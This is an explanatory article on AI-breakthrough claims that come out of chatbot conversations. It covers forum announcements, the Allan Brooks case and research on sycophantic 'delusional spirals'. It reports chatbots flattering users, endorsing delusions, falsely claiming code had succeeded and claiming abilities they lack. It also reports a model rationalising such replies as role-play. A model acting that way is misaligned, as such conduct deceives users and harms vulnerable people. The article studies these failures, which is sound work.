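# Claims of AI breakthroughs that come out of chatbot conversations: how they arise, how they spread and how to evaluate them

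## What is a chat-generated breakthrough claim, and what does one look like?

A chat-generated breakthrough claim is a public claim of a major advance that someone developed largely in conversation with a chatbot and did not test outside it. The claimed advance may be a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do), a theory of physics or consciousness, or a method for keeping AI systems safe. Since early 2025, many people without a research background have made such claims on personal blogs, the OpenAI and Google user forums, the programmers' site Hacker News, and LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish.

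Readers can usually check only one half of this definition, whether a post offers a test. It is harder to tell whether the post came out of a chatbot conversation, because only some authors mention that a chatbot helped them and the text itself rarely shows it.

### Basic terms

A chatbot produces its answers with a language model, a program that has learned to continue text. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are adjustable numbers called *weights*, which store what the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote for governments, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Post-training then gives the model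 its assistant character, partly by rewarding answers that raters prefer. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, illustrates the difference with the prompt "chili recipe". A model without post-training may continue with "chowder recipe, corn recipe" and a page number, as a website might, while a chatbot gives the recipe. Rewarding what raters like also encourages sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the evidence supports.

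The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. For each reply, the application gives the model the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, and the model computes its answer from that text and its weights. For what companies call a chatbot's *memory*, the application also saves notes about the user and inserts them into later conversations. A reply in *Thoughts?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, suggests opening a new chat and bringing up the details of the old one to see how little else carries over.

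In machine learning, an *architecture* is the plan of a network: which operations it performs, in what order, and which of its numbers training can adjust. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer. Software engineers use the word more loosely for any arrangement of components, so a diagram of boxes labelled "memory" and "reasoning" also counts. The announcements discussed here often shift from the loose sense to the strict one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a related distinction between models and systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. *Scaffolding* is the software that developers build around a model to let it plan or use tools.

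*Alignment*, finally, is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw.

### What the term leaves out

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* deals mainly with a related belief, that a particular chatbot has become conscious through its conversations with a particular user. This belief often appears alongside breakthrough claims. The essay's list of typical experiences includes a chatbot that picks a name for itself ("Nova" is common) and the joint discovery of a new framework for alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion" (recursion is a process that takes its own output as input). Whether a machine has experiences and whether a design works are separate questions, and evidence on one is little help in answering the other. Doubt about "awakened" chatbots also doesn't settle the larger question of machine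 consciousness. When a researcher objected in the comments that nobody knows whether language models have experiences, the essayist agreed that the question was open. The essay disputes a narrower idea, that special conversations with ordinary users make a chatbot conscious.

The OpenAI forum thread *I have programmed a customGPT with sentience named Aevira* combines the two kinds of claim, as a conversation about experience turns into a claim about engineering. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with instructions and files. The thread consists mostly of pasted ChatGPT replies. When asked about sentience, the chatbot answers no, "in the traditional sense", then describes itself as a "recursive intelligence". When asked how this came about, it produces a four-step history of a new kind of AI, including a table that contrasts the "static weights" of traditional AI with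 its own "curved memory vector".

Companies also announce breakthroughs, sometimes in equally grand language. SpaceDaily carried an announcement from Logical Intelligence, a firm that promotes "energy-based" models, which it says search for correct solutions instead of predicting words. The firm reported that its tool Aleph scored 76 percent on the Putnam Benchmark, which requires a system to produce verified mathematical proofs. It presented the score as a strong signal in favour of energy-based models, even though Aleph runs on top of a language model. That is a reason to question the firm's interpretation of the score, but the firm did report a score on a named test.

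Chat-generated breakthrough claims are most often confused with ordinary research that people do with AI help. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), a study of a decade of scientific writing, describes language models as widely used in scholarly work and good for researchers' productivity, but finds their effect on science as a whole limited so far. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles in health informatics, using a classifier to sort the recent ones into AI-assisted and independent. Some will have been misclassified, but the results did not support the idea that AI assistance is simply a sign of less serious scholarship. On LessWrong, the user eggsyntax (2025) added a note to *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* objecting to readers who had mocked the idea of using language models in science.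 The note argued that an idea's merit depends on its content and how well it fits the world, not on how somebody came up with it.

The term applies regardless of the claimant's credentials. It would cover an established researcher who published an untested theory from a chatbot conversation. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, recounts in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* a dialogue in which an AI agent on his organisation's internal chat server found a fault in the mathematics of its own honesty module and reprogrammed itself accordingly. Chat is central to the story, but it falls outside the definition because the discussion concerned running software, and somebody can compare the software's state before and after the change.

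### Four announcements

*The Black Paper*, posted on LessWrong, is among the more elaborate examples. It promises a route to AGI that needs no large-scale training, works in any domain, and improves "orders of magnitude faster than model training". The proposed method is "symbolic compression", which the text presents as a loop: experience → pattern → form → symbol → structure → recursion → generalization. The text gives no procedure for any step, and doesn't explain what turns a pattern into a form or how a program would notice that it had done so.

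It does contain an example. The author lists seventeen kinds of stagnation, including corporate bureaucracy, dead-end occupations, energy grids and palliative medicine, and then gives one "symbol" that is supposed to convey them all "without loss". The symbol is a block of structured text with a name ("Loop-Delayed Collapse"), three glyphs, a summary, some example domains and a note on usage. In computing, lossless compression means that the receiver can rebuild the original exactly. Nobody could rebuild the seventeen items from this block, which does not mention dead-end occupations, for example. The block is a summary, perhaps a useful one, with an identification code.

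Later parts of the post would be familiar to a programmer. The system compares an incoming prompt with stored symbols by "cosine nearness", a standard measure of how similar two texts are, and passes the closest ones to a language model. This is retrieval, a common way of supplying a chatbot with relevant documents. A seven-step procedure for alignment involves measuring "compression fidelity and drift vectors", but the post gives no formula or measured value for either. The author acknowledges that alignment here means fit to any chosen body of text and that the output is not safe by default, so the procedure does not solve the usual problem of alignment. The post links to a code repository and a website but reports no experiment. It does not mention a chatbot as the source of the ideas or the wording.

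The same developer, klietus, described the project differently to Hacker News readers in *Symbolic reasoning system with local inference and full auditability*. This description no longer mentions AGI. It presents a tool that works through complex decisions using more than a thousand symbols, runs on the user's own machine and records each step. klietus names the underlying model, an open-weight one from OpenAI, and asks for criticism of the design. A reader could try to find out whether this version is useful, and it may be.

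On OpenAI's forum, *We built a lawful-recursive AGI prototype with emotional coherence* announces an "AGI-adjacent architecture" that runs on top of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Its claimed benefits are a stable identity, long-range reasoning and consistent ethics across sessions. The specification consists of four phrases, each with a line of explanation. "Lawful recursion", for instance, is described as sending every step of reasoning through a fixed set of logical and ethical invariants, but the post doesn't list any of them. "Symbolic and phase-field sciences" are said to turn meaning and emotion into measurable interactions. In materials science, phase-field models describe how the boundary between a solid and a liquid moves, but the post doesn't explain what would correspond to that boundary in a conversation.

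The announcement reports good performance in "small-scale tests" as evidence, but does not give the number of tests, the tasks, the scores or a comparison with the same chatbots without the framework. It describes a working prototype but invites collaborators to formalise and benchmark the framework, so both still had to be done. It also gives a US patent application number with the prefix 63, which is used for provisional applications. These reserve a filing date, and the patent office does not examine them for merit. The announcement does not mention a chat origin. Some of its vocabulary ("soulstream", "curvature", "causal coherence") also appears in ChatGPT's replies in the Aevira thread, but this does not establish who or what wrote the announcement.

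*AGI Core Blueprint (Action Plan)*, also on OpenAI's forum, states its origin in its first line, "A conversation with ChatGPT". It is the most modest of the four, offering a plan rather than a finished system. The plan divides AGI into perception, memory, thought generation, decision-making and self-tuning, and describes thinking as a cycle of observing, recalling, filtering, deciding and learning from feedback. Every item names a real area of research, but the plan lists "learning how to learn" as a component, when it is something researchers would like a design to achieve. The text ends by asserting that all the key parts exist and only need combining. One friendly commenter called the scheme good but asked where the neural networks would go and how they would function.

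The last example is a draft of a few lines on LessWrong about a "proto-AGI" that corrects itself through logic and a memory that checks its own integrity. The author offers it for free and links to an archive of chat logs for public review. Publishing the logs is helpful because anyone can see how the idea developed and what the author and the chatbot each contributed. The logs can also show the chatbot saying that it is now checking its facts, but somebody would have to compare its answers with a source outside the conversation to learn whether they became more accurate.

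### What the announcements have in common

New terms come first, without definitions. "Drift", "coherence", "compression" and "resonance" all have technical meanings in some field, but the announcements use them without the quantities those meanings refer to. A definition would tell an outside reader what to measure. *The Black Paper*, for example, talks about raising "semantic density", but a reader cannot tell whether one text has more of it than another.

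The arrows in the loops, such as the one between "symbol" and "structure", don't stand for any defined operation. In a working engineering design, each arrow stands for an operation with a known input and output. In a transformer, for example, the step that lets one word draw on earlier words is a short formula that a student can program. A loop of undefined arrows can be applied to any subject, which is probably why the same one turns up applied to medicine, law, government and myth.

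A chat-generated breakthrough claim often lists benefits where results would normally go. For example, *The Black Paper* lists "epistemic integrity" and "drift-resistant reasoning" under the words "This produces", which presents aims as findings.

*Technical Framework for Building an AGI* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, builds its design mostly from standard parts, including a transformer, a database of vectors (lists of numbers that represent concepts) and textbook learning rules. Its architecture chapter also reports no experiment, but it is specific enough to be wrong. The article proposes that the system should suspect a contradiction when two vectors about the same thing, *v*₁ and *v*₂, are nearly opposite (*v*₁ ≈ −*v*₂). To repair the contradiction, it suggests adjusting the vectors to shrink |*v*₁ + *v*₂|², which reaches its minimum, zero, exactly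 when *v*₁ = −*v*₂. The proposed repair therefore pushes the two vectors toward the condition it is meant to correct. A reader with some algebra can find this mistake in a few minutes and suggest a correction, but no one can do the same for "emotional-curvature modeling".

### What a prompt-level system can and cannot change

Most of these "architectures" are built on someone else's chatbot. Those that consist of instructions or stored text that the user gives to the chatbot are *prompt-level systems*, which don't change the underlying model's weights.

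*Tips for Using ORSI AGI* (2025) is a very clear example of a chat-generated breakthrough claim. The "AGI" is a block of text, with a version number and a mode, that users paste into ChatGPT. Its author recounts building a theory of dark matter with language models, believing their replies when they seemed true, questioning them when they did not, and then "nudging the LLM model to fill the gaps". *Built a Symbolic System to Control and Audit GPT Interactions* (wk-al, 2025) describes a more orderly system, with more than 310 numbered entries, modules with names like THINK and DOUBT, and a startup file. Its logic is written in Markdown files (plain text with light formatting), which GPT-4o processes like any other text in its context window, though the developer insists that the system is not a prompt chain.

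Such text can set a tone, a format, a persona or an order of work, and it can improve answers. A commenter under *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* points out that chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps, started as a prompting trick. Developers later trained models to do it unprompted, with large gains in mathematics and programming. So a prompt-level system may contain a real discovery, and its author can show this by comparing the same model's answers to the same questions with and without the text.

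How a chatbot produces replies limits what pasted text can do. The text doesn't change the model's weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from it, and only saved notes remain after the conversation ends. The text also uses up part of the context window rather than enlarging it. Describing a mechanism in a prompt doesn't create that mechanism. A rule that every step must pass an ethical check makes some continuations more likely, but no separate process stops a step that fails. Similarly, wk-al hoped to force the model to be deterministic, but a prompt can't do that. A chatbot normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, and whoever runs the model controls the setting for this.

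Program code around the model can reject an answer and have the model try again. Klietus's system does this when the model calls a tool. The program checks whether the request is well formed and allows up to three retries, which by the developer's figures raised compliance from about 60 percent to over 99. This is ordinary scaffolding, and it checks the form of a request. The soundness of an argument is much harder to check this way.

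Some of the reported observations may still be accurate. The builders of the lawful-recursive prototype saw a stable "self" from session to session, which doesn't require a new architecture. People tend to see the same thing on several companies' chatbots if they open each session with the same description of a character.

### Warning signs, old and new

In September 2025 eggsyntax put together a list of signs for people who believe that they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Some of these are probably true, the post warns, of someone who has fallen into the trap:

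- A chatbot has confirmed that the breakthrough is important, either in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory switched on.
- It helped to think the idea through, and perhaps wrote code or put the idea into mathematical terms.
- The subject is physics, mathematics, AI, computer science, cryptography or consciousness, often several of them at once.
- The person has not published peer-reviewed research in the area.
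- Certain words keep appearing (recursive, fractal, quantum, emergent, coherence), together with newly coined ones.
- The chatbot praises the person as well as the idea, gives assurances that the person is not crazy, or treats doubt as a further sign that the discovery is valid.

The list is only a reason to check a claim, and eggsyntax presents it that way. It is based on experience with failed claims and doesn't include figures for how often sound work shows the same signs. Many good papers contain the word "recursive", for example.

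Lists of this kind are much older than chatbots. Wikipedia's *Crackpot index* traces them to Fred Gruenberger's "A Measure for Crackpots", published in December 1962 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The best-known one began on the physics boards of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) reprinted an early version for readers who wondered why so many revolutionary theories on bulletin boards sounded alike, and tentatively credited it to John Baez, a mathematical physicist. Baez's 1998 version, *The Crackpot Index*, awards points for faults, including two for each clearly vacuous statement, ten for each new term without a proper definition, ten for announcing a "paradigm shift" and forty for comparing oneself to Galileo. The highest penalty is fifty points, for a revolutionary theory that makes no concrete testable predictions.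 Caldwell, in *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, adapted the scheme for a mailing list about prime numbers. He advised members that it was usually best not to respond to such claims, and that any reply should be made "with gentleness and respect".

The new announcements still have the faults from the old lists that concern the theory itself: undefined terms and missing predictions. Much of Baez's index is about the theorist, with items for capital letters, misspelling Einstein and alleging a conspiracy by the scientific establishment. *The Black Paper* and the lawful-recursive prototype would score almost nothing on those items. They are tidy and courteous, and the prototype's builders ask for collaborators. Eggsyntax's list covers the conversation instead, because the chatbot now does some of what the theorist used to do, such as making flattering comparisons. Baez had also noticed authors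 who were no good at mathematics and only needed someone to put their theory into equations, which the chatbot now does for them.

People disagree about how much difference chatbots make. One commenter under eggsyntax's post thought people fool themselves in the same way with or without a language model, and that the difference was one of degree. Eggsyntax replied that chatbots had led many more people to believe in a breakthrough, perhaps ten times as many as before, but called that number a wild guess.

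The change is easier to document on the reader's side. Editors and reviewers have always used good writing as a rough first sign of good work, and *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested that habit on manuscripts from three archives. More complex prose went with better results in peer review among papers written without AI, but with worse results among AI-assisted papers. This means that polished prose is no longer a sign of good work when AI has supplied the polish. The result is compatible with the finding about health informatics, where AI assistance was not in itself a sign of poor scholarship.

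Formulas have lost some of their value as a signal in the same way. In the Aevira thread the user asks for the mathematics behind the system, and ChatGPT supplies an equation for how relevant a memory or a feeling is at a given moment:

Relevance = W_Ψ·Ψ + W_Σ·Σ + W_Φ·∂Φ/∂t + W_R·ΔR/Δt

The formula is valid notation for a weighted sum, the form a bank might use to score a loan application. But Ψ is "emotional charge" and Σ a "symbolic entanglement score", and the reply gives no way to measure either one and no values for the weights. In its one example, "identity loss" has an emotional charge of 0.92, a figure the chatbot generated as it did the surrounding words, without measuring anything. Eggsyntax describes worse cases among rejected posts, where authors add quantities in unrelated units, such as a level of meaning and the number of seconds since the Big Bang. Before about 2023, someone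 who could typeset a partial derivative had usually taken a course in which they would have lost marks for such a sum.

Working code can mislead too, because a program may run perfectly and still not do what its author believes. The commenter who told eggsyntax that chatbots make only a difference of degree recalls once thinking that they had solved P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They had found a clever way to turn a hard logic problem into a surprisingly easy one, but translating the easy problem's solution back into a solution of the original was as hard as the original problem. A program for the first step would have passed every test that its author thought to run. A chatbot can now write that program for someone who has never had to translate a solution back by hand and may not know that this step is needed.

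## How does a conversation convince someone that they have made a discovery?

A chatbot tends to agree with its user, and each reply builds on earlier agreement. If the user asks for proof or a frank opinion, the chatbot often supplies something that fits the story so far. Researchers call it a *delusional spiral* when a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief step by step over a long exchange. They have mostly studied people who came to serious harm, and many people who claim breakthroughs have probably been through something milder. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* treats the difference as one of degree, saying that a little chatbot praise leads people to overrate their ideas and a great deal can unbalance them.

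### The Allan Brooks case

The best-documented spiral is that of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from outside Toronto, then 47, who gave the New York Times his complete ChatGPT history. The newspaper published its reconstruction in August 2025, and DT Next reprinted it in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), in Toronto Life, added dates and the aftermath.

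On 6 May 2025, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT about the number. He said mathematics seemed to take a 2D approach to a 4D world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. After 36 messages, it wrote that he had "pierced the veil". That night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

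Over the following days, Brooks and ChatGPT developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT, which Brooks named Lawrence, suggested applying the theory to the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold) and then to cryptography. Brooks had no training in computing and ran code that he didn't understand. ChatGPT then told him that they had broken the encryption that protects payments and private messages, and urged him to warn the authorities.

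On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, attaching documents that the chatbot had prepared. He also messaged security specialists on LinkedIn, where he now described himself as an independent researcher. According to the Times, one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told him that the others were silent because the findings were so serious, and on 17 May it wrote that at least one security agency was probably watching him. It later called their collaboration the first recorded framework for AGI and claimed to have decoded a radio signal from deep space.

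By then Brooks was talking to the chatbot for more than ten hours a day, and eating and sleeping badly. The Times counted about 300 hours of conversation over 21 days, in which he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini, for a second time. When he first described the theory to Gemini, it replied that such a theory, if viable, would put him at a level almost without precedent in human history. On 24 May, after dozens of researchers had ignored his message from space, he opened a new Gemini chat. He realised that his earlier questions had been leading, so this time he described a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was that the discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real close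 to zero. He then relayed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until ChatGPT agreed that none of it was true. ChatGPT also claimed to have reported itself to a team at OpenAI, which it could not do.

Brooks now works full time for the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people with similar experiences. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that they rushed the model GPT-4o to market without adequate safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". He wants damages, warning labels, an independent monitor and automatic alerts to a user's emergency contacts. OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton wrote in March 2026. In a statement, the company called his experience heartbreaking and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

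### Where the agreement comes from

Sycophancy starts in post-training, when developers reward a model for replies that raters prefer. For some questions, such as those in school mathematics, they can reward the correct answer instead. Nobody has an answer key for a new theory of time, so the reward depends on whether raters liked the reply, and people tend to like agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) adds that users spend more time with agreeable chatbots. It cites a 2025 measurement that put the rate of sycophantic replies at 50 to 70 percent across a range of leading models.

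Developers can strengthen this tendency without intending to. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to prioritise user satisfaction through more personalisation, according to Milton. Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them whatever they wrote. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* mentions an exchange in which the model agreed with a user that it was too agreeable. Altman admitted that it "glazes too much", and within days OpenAI restored an earlier version. Brooks started his conversation about a week later, so he was apparently talking to the restored version, which was still sycophantic, though less extremely so.

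The model also tailors its agreement to the user. Language models are very good at inferring from small clues what kind of text should come next. The LessWrong essay quotes someone who had explored, as a hypothetical, the idea that the chatbot was conscious, and who recognised only in hindsight that they had asked leading questions and got leading answers. Similarly, a user who writes like a researcher close to a breakthrough gets the replies that a loyal assistant would give in a film about it.

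Such praise is poor evidence of quality. In the essay, the writer guesses that a chatbot will call almost anything good if its coherence is above three out of ten. Asking it to be "brutally honest" mostly makes it attack everything, which is no more informative. These are one writer's impressions from mid-2025, but the two Gemini answers show the same problem, because the verdict on the same theory changed with the wording of the question.

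### How the story keeps going

Praise in a conversation affects the replies that follow. If the exchange has treated an idea as revolutionary for several days, the most likely next reply will too. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member who reviewed the Brooks transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever the scene has established. By that comparison, telling Brooks to get some sleep would not have fit the story the conversation had established.

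The Times tested this by giving excerpts of the conversation, each fewer than 20 messages long, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and having each model write the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both models endorsed the claimed breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had, although neither had written the earlier praise. The test was small and used only one person's conversation. Still, Gemini rejected the theory when Brooks presented it in a first message but accepted it partway through the conversation, which suggests that the transcript itself accounts for much of the agreement.

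Starting a new chat used to clear the transcript. In early 2025 (February according to the Times, April according to Milton), OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that draws on previous chats and switched it on by default, so a fresh chat is, as Toner put it, not really fresh. The Times noticed that reports of delusional conversations increased at about the time the feature arrived. The timing is weak evidence that memory may contribute to them, and the experiments described below all left memory out.

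A user with doubts may ask for proof, as Brooks did. ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack the encryption, but when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. It also falsely claimed that it could keep working while he slept. The Times showed the formulas and programs to Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tao saw precise technical terms being blurred with looser meanings of the same words, and said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat". A model can generate a report of a successful simulation just as easily when no simulation has run, and a user who can't read code has only that report to rely on. Milton describes another member of Brooks's support group who worked for five months on an AI companion and a unified theory of physics. He learned that he had nothing only when programmers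 he hired found blocks of meaningless pseudo-code, each saved over the last.

The remaining safeguard is to ask the chatbot whether the discovery is real, but the question becomes part of the same transcript and the model answers it in character. On 13 May Brooks asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop and whether the discovery existed only inside their conversation, which was close to the truth. The chatbot denied this and added that the work was so new that it felt like a dream. When his brother suggested that he had delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT sent a long message with a section on why he didn't. It could have written these answers whether or not the theory was sound, so they were no evidence either way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety tools on one of the conversations, which had more than 200 messages. The tools classified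 86 percent of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 percent as flattery about how unique Brooks was.

### What nineteen people's chat logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, looked for the same patterns in a larger set of conversations. They obtained logs from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project or through journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest of which has 5,067 messages. Most were with GPT-4o.

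The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing one kind of behaviour by the user or the chatbot. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then processed every message together with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A score of at least 7, or 9 for some codes, counted as a match. To check the model, team members labelled 560 messages by hand, and its labels agreed with the majority's 78 percent of the time. Accuracy varied a lot between codes, as the last column shows.

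| Behaviour | Average share of that party's messages | Matches in the check that the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
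| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The grand-significance code matters most for breakthrough claims, but it is one of the least reliable, and the people who labelled messages for it hardly agreed with one another. The true share of messages that fit it is probably well below 37.5 percent. The figure for praise is more reliable. Moore and colleagues also combine the sycophancy codes into a single share of chatbot messages, which they give as more than 70 percent in one place and more than 80 percent in another.

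Nine of the 19 logs involve a new pseudoscientific theory. One user believed that they had found a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another came to believe in a method for seeing the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, and decided to inform space agencies. A third became convinced that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics. A fourth asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot responded with a "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then developed with it.

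Conversations tended to go on longer after messages that attributed grand significance to the user. Praise may keep people talking, or people may receive more praise in conversations that already absorb them. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

The percentages describe conversations that became spirals, and don't measure how often that happens. Everyone in the sample reported harm, and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot about a theory for months without coming to harm. Those people may have received just as much praise.

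### Can a careful reasoner be misled?

It is tempting to think that only gullible people would fall for this. Chandra and colleagues tested the idea with a mathematical model of a user who makes no errors of reasoning. The user wants to know whether a statement is true and starts at 50 percent. Each of 100 rounds has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief.
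2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question.
3. It reports one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic and picks whatever best supports the opinion just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability.

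Each fact is weak evidence, pointing to the truth three times out of five, so a fact on the false side multiplies the odds in favour of the falsehood by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. A user who starts at even odds and believes the chatbot is impartial will pass 99 percent confidence in the falsehood after seeing twelve more facts for it than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how many users ever reached that level of confidence. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the users ended up certain of something false.

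The team then tried two remedies. One was a chatbot that could report only true facts but still chose which ones. Fewer users came to believe the falsehood, but the rate still rose with π because the chatbot could pick facts that supported the user's view. When the user leans towards the falsehood, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64, so a chatbot that always flatters can truthfully encourage the error in 64 percent of rounds, against 40 percent for an impartial one.

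The other remedy was to warn the user, who then tries to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is while learning about the question. This helped a good deal, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, warned users still went wrong more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery became so obvious that the error rate fell again. With both remedies, errors still exceeded the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Warned users did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that selects true facts than with one that invents them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

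The model's most important simplification is that the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. A real person can run a test, look something up or ask an expert, and consulting a source outside the conversation led Brooks to stop believing in his discovery. The model does show that careful reasoning within the conversation may not be enough. It can't predict how many real users would go wrong, because the team chose its parameters only to be plausible.

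### Does the chatbot cause the belief or amplify it?

Chatbots may mostly attract people who were already inclined to such beliefs and amplify those beliefs. Psychiatric patients incorporated X-rays, radio and television into their delusions long before chatbots existed, and a technology can shape what a delusion is about without causing it. On this view, the people in the chat logs would have come to believe something similar anyway.

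It is unclear how far the chatbot alone accounts for what happened to Brooks, who had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant, but she also called the chatbot an accelerant. Brooks disputes the role of cannabis, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

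*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of messages in the same logs from 19 people to test whether the chatbot only echoes its user. If it does, its earlier messages shouldn't help to predict what the user writes next, once the user's own earlier messages are taken into account. In the paper's statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds of further ones, and this effect fades turn by turn. The effect can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages.

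Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tend to set off a delusion and the chatbot keeps it going, and that the chatbot's consistency with its own past replies matters more than its agreement with the user. Their statistical model fit the logs much worse without the chatbot's effect on the user (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it lost half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. Added up over the actual conversations, the strongest effect was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. This fits the Times's test, in which other companies' models continued a story that they had not started.

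Prediction doesn't prove causation. A turn towards mysticism, for instance, could make both parties' messages more delusional without either influencing the other. The labels contain errors, and the sample again includes only people who spiralled. The decisive experiment would randomly assign people to more or less sycophantic chatbots and wait for delusions to develop, which the team rightly calls unethical.

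Amplification can't fully explain supposed discoveries. A person's inclinations may explain why they accept a theory of everything, but in several of the logs the chatbot supplied part of the theory or the mistake it rested on.

### Do newer models still do it?

Newer models do it less, though all those tested so far still do it to some extent. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns. Another language model played a user drawn to conspiracies, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. Most tests use the programming interface (API), so for half of the conversations research assistants pasted the messages by hand into the ChatGPT website. Two research assistants graded every reply.

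On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and it flattered more often than it pushed back. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, but by October the ratio had reversed. A test result may therefore not hold for the same product a few weeks later. The graders agreed with each other only moderately, and the test conversations lasted 20 turns, which is much shorter than the conversations in which people have spiralled.

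*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from real conversations of 18 people who had reported harm, and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. One group of behaviours it measured covers endorsing delusions, claiming sentience or abilities that the chatbot lacks, and talking of awakening. The original replies showed these behaviours 86 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.4, 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70 percent for one version of Grok 4.20. Part of the drop comes from the choice of excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, rather than from progress. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50 percent.

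Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference. The reasoning of one Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, may help explain why longer thinking doesn't always help. It often justified the model's replies as compliant with safety policies by describing the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. Models also did somewhat worse with longer conversation histories. For GPT-5.4, each extra 100 earlier messages raised the rate of the same group of behaviours by about four percentage points, after the team adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already shown them.

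The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and companies have since released stronger ones. The method also starts each model in the middle of a spiral that another chatbot helped create, so it measures how well the model recovers. A model that recovers badly might never have led a user into one by itself.

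## Why are the claims published, where do they go and how many are there?

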